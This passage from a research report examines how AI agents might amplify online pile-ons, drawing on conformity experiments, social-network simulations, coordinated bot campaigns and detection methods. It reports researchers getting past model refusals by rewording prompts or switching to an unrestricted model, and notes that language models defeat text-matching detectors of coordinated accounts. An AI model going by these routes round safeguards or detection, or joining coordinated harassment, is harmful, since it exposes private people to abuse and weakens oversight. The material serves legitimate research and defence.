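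Correlated ratings also don't imply equally correlated hostile reactions. Suppose each agent privately scores how bad a post is and replies with hostility only to the worst 1%. Two agents whose scores correlate at 0.65 will often disagree about which posts belong in that 1%. If the scores follow a bell curve, r for the hostile replies is only about 0.2. The number of hostile replies from 10,000 agents would still have a standard deviation of around 460.

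Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgements affect the people judged. Twenty firms with the same job description each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job. Similarly, some posts deserve the criticism they get, and a high r doesn't distinguish them from posts that many agents have misread in the same way.

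### Shared moral leanings

Models also share some habits of moral judgement. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans. The models and the people each answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the dilemmas, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. They also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases reappeared in a second study with 474 new participants and in a third based on everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

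The fourth study suggests why different companies' models share these biases. A version of Llama trained only on large amounts of text didn't show them, but the version its developer then trained to behave as a chatbot did. Most companies train their chatbots in broadly similar ways, so agents with unrelated owners could have the same biases.

A preference for doing nothing might make agents slower to join a pile-on, although Cheung and colleagues tested advice, not replies to posts. The tendency to say "no" could lead agents to either condemn or defend someone, depending on how the question is worded. Many agents might answer no to "Was it acceptable to throw the books away?", which condemns Ruth, and also answer no to "Did the librarian do anything wrong?", which defends her. The wording of one widely shared post could therefore lead thousands of agents to take the same side.

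The closest evidence on blaming a particular person comes from the same Reddit forum, where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 1,618 of these stories, with 51,776 verdicts from commenters, and had ten models judge each story as many times as people had. When nearly all commenters agreed, the models gave similar verdicts. When commenters were evenly divided, even the best models often repeated one verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. On these divided stories, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the commenters' share by about 34 percentage points on average.

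The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values the models mentioned in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common values in people's explanations.

Commenters' verdicts are correlated too. The forum posts that Russo and colleagues collected were spread fairly evenly between those that divided commenters and those on which they agreed. This implies a correlation of very roughly 0.2 to 0.3 between two commenters. A model that always gave the same verdict on the same story, condemning some people and excusing others, would have a correlation of 1 with its copies. The repeated verdicts on divisive stories suggest that the models' correlation is well above the commenters', but the study doesn't report it.

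The leniency in this study may not apply to a pile-on. On the forum, the person being judged tells the story and can explain the burst pipe, whereas in Ruth's case the agents would see a screenshot chosen by someone mocking her.

Models don't agree on every moral question. Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of ethical dilemmas about people with protected characteristics. All nine were biased, but whom they favoured depended on the model and the situation. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on choices a self-driving car might face. Larger models agreed with people on basics such as saving more lives, but some judgements shifted when companies updated their models. An update can change how thousands of agents react at once, even if their owners do nothing.

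### Following a visible majority

In all the studies described so far, each model answered alone. Agents on a social platform often see earlier replies, which can make their reactions more alike. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people sometimes give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line when everyone before them has given it. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) describes similar tests on 12 open models that can interpret images. The models had to say which of two lines, colours or boxes of dots matched a reference. For each model, the researchers kept only the images it always got right on its own, then told it that up to ten other participants had chosen the wrong answer.

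Every model became more likely to give the wrong answer, and some almost always did so when the group was large. The models conformed more on harder tasks, and most also conformed more when told that other participants would see their answer, as everyone would on a public platform. But conformity fell markedly if a fifth of the earlier answers were correct, and almost disappeared if half were. A few early replies defending Ruth might therefore stop many agents from joining in.

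Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much weaker conformity. They gave 12 open models written questions, mostly on science and logic, along with seven matching wrong answers. The models switched to the wrong answer only 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% when told to reason step by step first. The small model Llama-3.2-3B conformed 40.8% of the time, while none of the others exceeded 17%. The two studies differ in tasks, models and measures of conformity, so neither study gives a general rate. Many current agents reason before they answer, so the 6.7% figure is more relevant to them.

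The studies also seem to disagree about whether models conform more to people or to other AIs. Bellina and colleagues found that models conformed less when the other participants were "chatbots". Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed more to AI assistants (17.4%) than to people (11.8%). This may be because Soffer and colleagues had told each model that it was an AI assistant like some of the others. In both studies, models followed a group more readily when told they belonged to it, even if the group was identified only by a letter or a colour. An agent told that it is "a fellow parent" might therefore be more easily swayed by a crowd of angry parents.

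Questions about lines and science have right answers, but whether Ruth deserves blame is largely a matter of opinion. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied opinions. They created groups of 50 agents running on the same model and gave each agent one of two opposing positions, such as "rehabilitative justice" and "punitive justice". They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's position and asked which position it supported. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of positions.

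One formula described almost all the results. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds the second position to 1 if everyone holds the first. The probability that an agent picks the first position is

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own preference for the first position.

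Suppose the first position is "leave the librarian alone", β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly divided group picks this lenient position 69% of the time, but only 8% of the time if it sees 90% of the group condemning her. A group that starts out condemning her will therefore keep doing so, although the same agents would have become lenient if they had started evenly divided.

This can happen only if β is above 1 and the agents' own preference is weak enough. Both conditions held for more than 60% of the pairs with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini model and about 30% with a small version of GPT-5. It didn't happen with renewable energy and fossil fuels, where Gemma agents always ended up favoring renewable energy, even when nearly all of them started out favoring fossil fuels.

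These experiments probably exaggerate conformity. The agents had no memory, saw no arguments and could reply only with the name of a position. The researchers had also turned off or minimised reasoning in models that offered it. An agent reading Ruth's thread could also find her explanation if it fetched more than the screenshot.

Findings differ on whether better models conform less. Bellina and colleagues found that larger models resisted conformity better on simple visual tasks, while De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely on matters of opinion. Both could be true, since a capable model can check which line is longer but not whether a stranger deserves blame.

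### Early opinions and shared habits

The order in which agents arrive also matters. According to the "spiral of silence" theory, people keep unpopular opinions to themselves for fear of isolation, which makes the majority look even larger. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens with language models. They had 100 agents rate new films one after another, from 1 to 10, using GPT-4o-mini and several open models. Some agents had a persona with an occupation and interests, and some saw the average of the earlier ratings.

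Agents that had no persona and couldn't see the average gave almost identical positive ratings. Those with only a persona disagreed with one another throughout. Those that saw only the average stuck to it, so whichever side led at the start stayed ahead. When agents had both, opinions varied at first, but once one side gained a small lead, that side usually grew until the other almost vanished.

The last combination is the most like a social platform, where agents have different instructions but can see what others have said. The experiment also found that agents whose personas closely matched a film's subject stayed closer to the average rating. If the same applied to posts, agents set up to follow news about schools would be the most likely both to find Ruth's photograph and to side with the crowd commenting on it. But an average rating is a much simpler signal than a thread of comments,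 and the agents rated films, not people.

Agents can also come to agree without seeing a majority. In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, agents worked in pairs. Each agent picked a name from a list of ten, and both gained points if they picked the same one. Each had access only to its last five rounds and wasn't told it belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 agents settled on a single name within about 15 rounds with three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of up to 200 did the same.

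The agents settled on some names more often than others, even when they had shown no preference in their first round. The bias developed as the agents built up different memories of what had worked. Testing one agent at a time may therefore not show how a group will behave. The result is less relevant to a pile-on than the studies of visible majorities, because the agents earned points for agreeing and met repeatedly. Strangers' agents that each reply to Ruth once have little chance to develop a convention about her.

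Agents that agree with one another may also influence people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups of people and AI agents that had to agree on a description. As the share of agents rose, the range of wording narrowed and the pressure to conform increased. People were less willing to adopt wording they thought came from an AI, which would limit the effect where readers recognise agents.

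### What makes agents react differently

On a real platform, r should be lower because owners write different instructions and agents accumulate different memories. The film experiment suggests that detailed personas can produce real disagreement, at least while agents can't see what others think. Simpler personas may have little effect. When Russo and colleagues gave models the ages and genders of typical commenters, the models' spread of verdicts came no closer to the commenters'. Mixing models helped slightly, reducing the average gap between models and people from 25 percentage points for the best single model to 22.

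Random sampling keeps agents from being exact copies, but it doesn't seem to make them very different. In the *Artificial Hivemind* study, 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 in similarity under a setting designed to produce more varied text. Changing the instructions was more effective, and reliably increased variety in a study by Schaeffer and colleagues.

Bursts of hostile reactions are smaller when agents see different feeds. If each of the 10,000 agents independently had a one-in-ten chance of seeing a given post, the post that drew 1,090 hostile reactions in the simplest pattern would draw about 109. But platforms tend to show popular posts to everyone at once, so this protection would be weakest for posts that are already spreading.

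Agents that react alike can also hold back together. In the simplest pattern, the same correlation explains both the one post that draws 1,090 hostile responses and the ten that draw none. The preference for inaction, the lenient verdicts and the positive film ratings suggest that many models are mild when nobody has set a different example. If so, agents are more likely to enlarge a pile-on that people have started than to start one themselves.

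Shared restraint can also fail for all the agents at once. Suppose developers train their models not to criticise private individuals, and this reduces p from 1% to 0.1% while r stays at 0.1. The average falls from 100 hostile reactions per post to 10. In the simplest pattern, however, about one post in a hundred still draws roughly 1,000, so the training makes bursts about nine times rarer but hardly any smaller. This could happen if the models handled most accusations well but shared a blind spot, such as accusations that sounded like concern for children.

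### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured r for agents condemning a named person. The 0.65 for résumés concerns suitability for a job, and the Reddit verdicts concern anonymous people describing their own behaviour. The conformity experiments show that a visible majority can lead agents to agree with it, but not how often those agents would then attack someone. The example above therefore uses an r of 0.1 only as an illustration.

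Researchers could measure r without harming anyone by writing several thousand invented posts accusing fictional people, showing each to a few hundred agents with different models, instructions and memories, and counting the hostile replies. Having many posts matters more than having many agents, because r depends on how the number of hostile replies varies from post to post, and a burst might occur on only one post in a hundred. Repeating the test with angry, mixed and friendly replies already beneath each post would separate the tendencies the agents share from the influence of earlier replies. Even a small r would matter. With 10,000 agents, an r of 0.01 makes the standard deviation of the number of hostile replies about ten times what it would be if the agents reacted independently.

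## What simulated social networks show, and how far to trust them

A test with invented accusations would measure how agents react to a single post. Researchers use social simulations to study what happens when agents also repost, follow and answer one another over many rounds. In these simulations, language-model agents play the users of an artificial platform, in most cases as stand-ins for people, because the researchers want to know how a human crowd would behave. None of the simulations below staged a pile-on, but several tested things that matter in one, such as whose posts get attention and whether a few extreme voices can influence everyone else.

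### How a simulation runs

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a fairly simple platform with 500 users. They took each user's age, gender, income, education, religion, politics and interests from an American election survey. A language model then added an occupation and hobbies and wrote a short biography from these details. An invented example is a 52-year-old Republican dental hygienist who goes to church and breeds spaniels.

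At each step, the program picks a user at random and builds a feed of ten posts, five from accounts the user follows and five popular posts from other accounts. The model receives the user's biography and the feed, along with ten news headlines if the user is considering a new post. It chooses whether to write about one of the headlines or repost something, and whether to follow anyone. The program records the choice, which can change what other users see later. After 10,000 steps, each user has had about 20 turns, and the researchers measure who follows whom and whose posts have spread. Larooij and Törnberg ran the simulation five times because early chance events can affect the outcome.

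Other simulations let agents comment, or give each agent a memory that it updates after every round. To simulate Ruth Calder's day, a researcher would put the mocking repost into some agents' feeds, add replies to the list of possible actions and count how many agents criticised her.

### Extreme voices

In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, about 92% of follow links were between users in the same political group (the share of links between groups minus the share within them was −0.84). The most-followed tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and the most-reposted tenth of posts got 90% of all reposts. Users with more partisan profiles had slightly more followers and reposts.

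This last pattern matters most for outrage, but it was the weakest. The correlation between partisanship and followers averaged 0.11, which means partisanship accounts for only about 1% of the differences in follower numbers. The correlation was between 0.12 and 0.14 in four of the runs and 0.01 in the fifth, so a single run might have shown almost no correlation.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that all three patterns can arise without an algorithm that ranks posts by engagement. Their basic platform doesn't quite test this, because half of each feed was posts chosen for their popularity. The version that replaced those posts with recent ones is a better test. Users still followed their own side, and the advantage of partisan users grew, but the most-followed user averaged only 56 followers, compared with 203 on the basic platform. Ranking therefore seems to explain much of the concentration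 of attention, but not the other two patterns.

The study tested six changes, including showing recent posts, each in a more extreme form than a real platform would probably accept. Most did little, and some improved one thing while making another worse. For example, promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning reduced the advantage of partisan users but concentrated attention on a narrow set of posts.

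The simulated users could not reply to one another, so the simulation can't show how hostile they would have been. "Extreme" described a user's politics, not the tone of their posts. The results are relevant to whose accusation would reach a large audience, but not to what that audience would do to the accused.

Extreme users could also change what everyone else thinks. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, tested this with groups of 104 agents, a few of which were instructed never to change their position. The agents exchanged messages for up to five rounds and then answered questions on seven-point scales. In a scenario about a banking crisis, four of the questions covered matters such as whether agents would join a bank run or pass on rumours. The average answer to these moved towards the extremists by 2.80 points when there was one extremist, and by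 2.83 points when there were five or ten.

Surprisingly, one extremist had practically the same effect as ten. Excluding the extremists' own fixed answers, the ordinary agents moved by about 2.8 points in both cases. A single persistent voice may be enough, but Chen and colleagues measured the change from a survey taken before any discussion and had no comparison group that discussed the crisis without an extremist. News of mortgage defaults and hidden losses might have alarmed the agents anyway.

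They did include such a comparison in another experiment, based on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. When the extremists always betrayed, the cooperation rate among agents running on GPT-5.5 fell from 95.4% to 83.0%. That drop includes the five extremists' own betrayals. If all agents played equally often, the rate among ordinary agents must have fallen to about 87%. So the extremists did change how others behaved, although some of the change may be retaliation against them.

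The choice of model mattered much more than the number of extremists. In an election scenario with five extremists, average answers moved by 2.8 to 2.9 points with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, but by only 0.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Refusals don't explain the gap, because none of the models refused to take part. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether Claude's answers moved less because the extremists had less effect on them or because the scenario itself did.

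### Comparisons with real platforms

Simulations are more convincing when their results match real events. Huang, whose Bluesky cascades supplied some of the earlier estimates of k, also tested whether agents could reproduce those cascades better than simpler models could. All the simulations used the real network of followers. In the fixed-rule models, each user reposted with a set probability, which in some versions depended on the user's connections or past interest in hateful posts. In the full agent simulation, GPT-4o-mini received the post, a profile of the user and a summary of who had already reposted it, and estimated the probability that the user would repost it too. Simpler agent versions left out the individual profiles or the information about other users.

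The table gives the average errors for three hateful cascades, so lower numbers are better.

| Feature of the real cascade | Fixed-rule models | Full agent simulation | Simpler agent versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of reposters who were hostile | 0.66–0.69 | 1.00 | 0.33–1.38 |
| How far reposts favoured links between users with similar histories of engaging with hate | 0.014–0.048 | 0.079 | 0.059–0.213 |
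| Average distance between reposters in the chain of reposts | 1.06–1.07 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.99 |
| Percentage of reposters from other communities | 1.99–4.40 | 1.89 | 1.43–2.50 |

The full agent simulation did worse than the fixed-rule models on two of the four features. It beat them on the other two, but a simpler agent version did better still on each. Its main advantage was responding to content. With the same users and network, 98% to 100% of its simulated reposters were hostile when the post was hateful, and none were when the post was about entertainment. The fixed-rule models can't make this distinction because their rules don't use the post's content.

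Even this advantage is partly due to Huang's prompt, which included repost rates of 0.7 to 0.95 for inflammatory posts among hostile users with a history of engaging with toxic content. None of the simulations could predict the size of the hateful cascades, because most of the real reposters could not be reached through the follower network. The comparison also left out the three cascades most like a pile-on, in which most reposters did not share the hostile stance.

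Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, made a more thorough comparison. They simulated the technology forum of Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit, using posting rates and user turnover set from real data. They ran the 30-day simulation 30 times and compared the results with 30 real 30-day periods. The simulated forum had about the right number of users (610 simulated, 591 real) and threads (593 simulated, 569 real), but too many comments (904 simulated, 733 real).

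Average toxicity was also somewhat too high, at 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.119 on the real forum. Simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones, but comments were about 15% less toxic, so the two errors partly cancelled out in the average. Most of the hostility toward someone in Ruth's position comes in the comments, where the simulation understated it.

Activity and connections were also less concentrated in the simulated forum than on Voat. The most active 1% of users started 5.1% of the threads, compared with 30.4% on Voat, and the best-connected 1% in the reply network had 7.2% of the connections, compared with 20.3%. A pile-on is an extreme case, with thousands of accounts replying to one person, so a simulation could match a real forum's averages on an ordinary day and still produce far too few pile-ons.

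Hostility also didn't build up within threads. Comments were more toxic than opening posts, but a statistical test found no further increase as a thread got deeper. This is unsurprising, because Tomašević and colleagues showed the agents at most three earlier items when they opened a thread and gave them no memory, so they couldn't remember hostile exchanges from one day to the next.

### Too little anger

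A realistic simulated crowd also has to get angry about the same things real people do. *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (Marigliano, Carragher and Carley, 2026) had 537 simulated American and Canadian personas post over ten rounds about two events from 2022, the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade and the launch of a suicide hotline. It compared the emotions in these posts with Facebook users' reactions to stories about the same events.

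The personas reproduced some of the differences between groups. For example, younger and more left-leaning personas responded to the court's decision with more anger. But overall, the personas expressed less anger than people did, and giving them more detailed profiles widened the gap. With only demographic details, the average anger score for the court's decision was 0.227. When the researchers added moral values, personality traits and cues about how the persona should feel about the event, anger fell to 0.100, while fear rose from 0.060 to 0.457 and sadness from 0.100 to 0.566.

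The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Facebook users clicked a button while the personas wrote posts, so their anger levels can't be compared directly. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, with average anger of about 0.24 in each country but no higher than 0.05 in any of the communities that made up those countries. The simulation also reproduced mockery poorly. On Facebook, right-leaning users reacted to the decision with less anger and more "Haha" clicks, whereas right-leaning personas mostly became less emotional. Mockery can start a pile-on as easily as anger can, as happened with the post that exposed Ruth.

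Training models on people's ratings is one likely reason for the missing anger, and it may also explain the agreeable tone on Moltbook. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, explains that such training makes a model more helpful, but also inclined to agree with the user's assumptions, avoid contradiction and refuse requests on sensitive subjects. This makes it a poor substitute for a person who sticks to an unpopular opinion under pressure.

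In an early trial, Huang prompted the models to play a user and decide whether to repost. The repost rate was 0% to 5% for hateful posts and 92% for the entertainment post, partly because the models refused the hateful ones. Huang therefore changed the prompt to ask for a prediction of what the user would do. Tomašević and colleagues avoided refusals by using Dolphin Mistral, a model without the usual restrictions, and assigning each agent a level of toxicity.

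Making AI agents more agreeable doesn't necessarily make a crowd of them less hostile. Two agents that avoid contradicting each other won't quarrel, so a simulation will tend to understate arguments. But when 900 people have already condemned someone, avoiding contradiction means taking their side. Training models to be agreeable could therefore make a simulated pile-on more polite but also larger, so we can't correct the results simply by assuming that real people would behave worse.

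### Results that come from the instructions

Many simulations have more basic problems. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers against six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another and remember what has happened. Researchers should not steer them towards a result or let them guess the purpose of the experiment, and should check the results against data about real people. The audit found that 91.1% of the simulations failed at least one requirement and only 14 met all six. Among those with enough information to judge, researchers avoided steering the agents in only 47%, concealed the purpose in 38% and used suitable real data in 36%.

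The researchers then repeated five published experiments with these problems corrected. In one, about fake news, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Without this instruction, the share of agents that believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%. In another experiment, agents had seemed to form friendships and enmities according to a well-known theory, under which the enemy of a friend is an enemy. The share of groups that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to work out these relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt.

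A third experiment is relevant to the conformity studies described earlier. In the original version, a model received a count of how many others had chosen each answer. In the corrected version, it had to work this out from a discussion, and it changed its own answer less often. Bellina, Soffer and De Marzo and their colleagues also gave models other participants' answers in a ready-made form, so they may have overstated how readily an agent would follow the crowd in a real thread. However, many platforms display the number of likes and reposts, so giving agents counts is not always artificial. In a corrected experiment on how social networks grow, a few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest.

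The audit also has weaknesses. It used language models to judge whether the instructions steered the agents, and these models disagreed widely. GPT-5.6-Terra approved 28% of the simulations and Gemini-3.7-Flash 73%, and the models' agreement with human judges was only moderate on average. Models identified the purpose of an experiment in 65% of cases when the researchers asked them to. This suggests they were able to guess it, but it doesn't show that they did so during the simulation or behaved differently as a result.

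Small choices can also change the outcome unintentionally. Tomašević and colleagues found that more neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47%. Results also varied between models in Chen and colleagues' study and between runs in Larooij and Törnberg's. Any result from one model, one prompt and one run is therefore weak evidence about people.

Simulations can still get some things right. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes a simulation in which 13,835 agents responded to real Twitter posts over 20 rounds. Adding verified news to their feeds increased their engagement with news. A comparable study with people found an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added. This agreement may not extend to pile-ons, because a model's training is more likely to interfere with insulting a stranger than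 with sharing news.

### Stand-ins for people, or agents as themselves

These objections are strongest when agents stand in for people. The same experiment can also test the agents themselves, in which case their lack of anger is a finding rather than an error. *The PIMMUR Principles* treats studies of AI societies for their own sake as a separate kind of research.

In Huang's early trial, for example, the agents passed on very little of the hate, so the trial failed as a model of Bluesky users, who did spread the hateful posts. It is still mildly reassuring as a test of agents, because an owner might well set up an agent with the same kind of prompt. But the result may not carry over to Ruth's case, because a post about a skip full of books contains nothing that would obviously trigger a refusal.

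In all 30 runs of the Voat simulation, agents that Tomašević and colleagues had labelled "moderately" toxic wrote more toxic posts than the others. A hostile operator who picks an unrestricted model can apparently adjust how toxic its agents are by changing a word or two in their profiles.

A simulation meant to imitate people should use whichever model behaves most like them, while a test of agents should use the models, instructions and software that agents' owners actually use. Larooij and Törnberg, Huang, and Marigliano and colleagues all relied mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so their results may have little bearing on agents running on the models of late 2026. Chen and colleagues used models much closer to current ones.

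Most of these simulations also ran every agent on the same model, which may exaggerate how often agents react alike. The list of possible actions affects how agents behave too, as the checklist did on Moltbook. For example, agents can't quarrel if the simulation doesn't let them reply to each other.

Even a realistic test of agents would supply only some of the numbers in the branching model. Researchers could estimate how strongly agents provoke one another (k_AA) by letting them exchange messages, and how strongly people provoke agents (k_AH) by showing agents real posts from angry people. But measuring how strongly agents provoke people (k_HA) and how strongly people provoke one another (k_HH) would take an experiment with human participants. Simulated people are a poor substitute because they show less anger than real ones and may give in to a majority more easily.

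## Coordinated campaigns run with AI agents

In most of the simulations, agents acted separately and no one gave them a shared target, but an organiser can direct many agents at the same person. The 200 accounts imagined earlier, each criticising Ruth Calder under an invented name, could match the worst hour of her day even if no real person criticised her. Organisers ran campaigns with paid staff and simple scripts long before language models existed, so there is some evidence of what such campaigns achieve and how to recognise them.

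### What platforms prohibit

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts acting together under a common organiser while hiding that they do so. In *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook* (Gleicher and Rodriguez, 2018), two Facebook employees described it as networks of accounts or pages misleading others about who they are and what they are doing. Most of the inauthentic activity Facebook saw was spam, usually posted for money rather than politics.

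Facebook acted against coordinated campaigns because they were deceptive, and had removed more than 50 networks in a year. Coordination alone can't be the offence, because political campaigns routinely ask their supporters to post together, as a researcher quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* points out. Falsehood can't be the test either, because most posts in these campaigns are not provably false and would be acceptable if real users had shared them, according to Gleicher (2019) in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*. Under this approach, a real parent would be allowed to post a reproach such as "I'd expect better from a school librarian", but someone running 200 fake parent accounts would not be allowed to post it through them.

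The company, now called Meta, used to apply the term only to operations that mainly sought to manipulate public debate. Its current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy drops that condition. It covers particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. An attack on a private person like Ruth fits this wording more easily than the old one. The policy also forbids using fake accounts to file abusive reports against someone. Such reports can silence a target without any visible posts.

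Meta has a separate rule against "brigading", in which people work together to harass or silence others through mass posting or commenting. In December 2021, Meta (2021) reported removing a network from Italy and France that had subjected medical professionals, journalists and elected officials to mass harassment. Meta linked it to an anti-vaccination movement called V_V. *Viral Vendetta* (2021), a report by the social network analysis company Graphika, described the accounts as a mixture of authentic, duplicate and fake ones. A doctor could therefore have received messages from organisers, sincere believers and invented people, so the outrage can't be classified as wholly real or wholly manufactured.

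### Bots before language models

Researchers first studied automated accounts mostly in political disputes. *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) analysed about 3.6 million tweets posted around Catalonia's independence referendum of 1 October 2017. A classifier labelled nearly one in three users as a bot, and these accounts produced 23.6% of all posts and 38.8% of replies.

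The figure for replies seems the most relevant to pile-ons, but replies were rare. The bots in Catalonia mostly passed on what others had written. Retweets made up 74% of their interactions with people and mentions 25%, which leaves about 1% for replies.

They also interacted most with the people who were already the most popular, which Stella and colleagues interpret as strategic targeting. The pattern was not a coincidence, because it disappeared when the researchers rewired the network at random. However, a program that reposts whatever is popular would produce the same pattern without any strategy.

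The bots' interactions matched the tone of the people around them, negative among supporters of independence and positive among opponents. When the researchers read a sample of 2,413 tweets, they found that bots had mainly spread headlines from prominent news accounts, at a time when the news included police violence against voters. A few hostile associations, including those around a hashtag meaning "they are beasts", came only from bots. The study is good evidence that bots multiplied negative material people were already sharing, but weaker evidence that they added much of their own. It can't show whether this made anyone angrier, because it measured posts and not readers' reactions.

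*Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) later examined the same referendum and France's Yellow Vest protests. Many accounts that behave like bots belong to newspapers and journalists, so the study separated accounts that Twitter had verified from those it had not. Unverified bots retweeted more than their numbers would predict, but other users retweeted the verified media accounts far more. After adjusting for followers and activity, the study found that the bots were only slightly more central to the network than ordinary people.

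Bots may even weaken a crowd. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, followed users at the core of the Black Lives Matter protests on Twitter from the peak in June 2020 to September. Groups that had interacted more with bots at the peak later lost more of the retweeting links among their human members. If the same happened in a pile-on, bots would help scatter the people taking part. But this is a correlation, and bots may gather where a topic is most fashionable, in crowds that would have broken up quickly anyway. Most pile-ons also end long before the three months covered by the study.

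### How researchers detect coordination

A single account in a campaign can look normal, so researchers compare accounts with one another. The method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) assumes that unconnected people behave more or less independently, so a surprising similarity between two accounts is suspicious. The researchers choose something that accounts might share, such as an image, a retweeted message or a time of posting. They link each account to the items it used, then link accounts to each other according to how many items they have in common. After removing the weaker links, they examine the clusters that remain.

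*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) lists other links that researchers use, including identical text, similar text, the same web address and replies to the same post. Language models affect some of these much more than others. In the 2010s, an organiser attacking Ruth might have had four accounts post "Shame on any school that throws away books." A search for repeated text would have found them immediately. Four accounts using a language model might write instead:

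- "Our village library would have loved these."
- "Is nobody at this school embarrassed?"
- "I thought librarians were meant to protect books."
- "My daughter saves her pocket money for novels, and then I see this."

The four replies have almost no wording in common. Software that compares meanings might detect that they all express disapproval, but so do hundreds of replies from real people.

The accounts' choice of targets is still informative, although the fact that they all replied to Ruth is not. Researchers usually give more weight to rare items. One common weight is

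log(number of accounts in the collection / number of accounts that share the item)

If all 11,000 accounts in the collection replied to Ruth's post, that post has a weight of log(1), which is zero. If only 20 of them also replied to an obscure post about a bakery in another town, that post has a weight of log(550), or about 6.3. If the same four accounts had all replied to several such obscure posts, they would stand out however they worded their replies.

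The timing of accounts' activity can also be evidence of coordination. Suppose two accounts are each active in 12 of the 48 half-hours in a day. If they picked their half-hours independently and at random, they would overlap in 12 × 12/48 = 3 of them on average, and the chance of overlapping in ten or more would be about one in 1.7 million. Even an overlap that large doesn't prove that two particular accounts are connected, because 11,000 accounts form about 60 million pairs, and around 36 of those pairs would overlap that much by chance. But it would be very hard to explain by chance a group of 200 accounts in which most pairs overlapped that much.

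Unconnected people look more synchronised than the calculation allows because they don't post at random times. They sleep at night and rush to comment when a story breaks. A fairer test repeatedly shuffles which account shared which item, while preserving patterns such as the busy hours, and counts how often the shuffled data contain as much overlap as the real data. Pacheco and colleagues proposed a shuffling test for future work. In their study, they mostly kept only the strongest links (the top 0.5% in two of their five cases) and checked the resulting clusters by hand.

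Coordinated accounts can be open about what they are doing. Pacheco and colleagues' method found 404 accounts that posted the same sequences of hashtags on one day in October 2018. They were using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on users' behalf after deaths from gun violence. Coordinated accounts are also not always automated. In two of the three cases where the researchers could check, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores on a bot detector.

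AI agents with unconnected owners could cause a similar confusion if they respond alike. If a thousand of them made similar points about Ruth within the same half-hour, their posts would look less independent than the method expects, and an investigator might conclude that somebody had organised an attack. Evidence of a common operator, such as shared login records, would help show whether somebody had, but outside researchers rarely have it.

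### A botnet that gave itself away

Researchers discovered an early campaign that used a language model because its operators had carelessly published some of ChatGPT's refusals, which at the time often began with words such as "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters were probably people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious websites, which led the researchers to a network of 1,140 accounts that they named fox8 after one of the sites.

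The fox8 accounts used stolen photographs and mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They followed one another, and each was about twelve times as likely to have replied to another fox8 account as accounts in a comparison group were to have replied to each other. These patterns of contact revealed the network. Tools that judge accounts one at a time did badly, and Botometer, a widely used bot detector, recognised almost none of the accounts.

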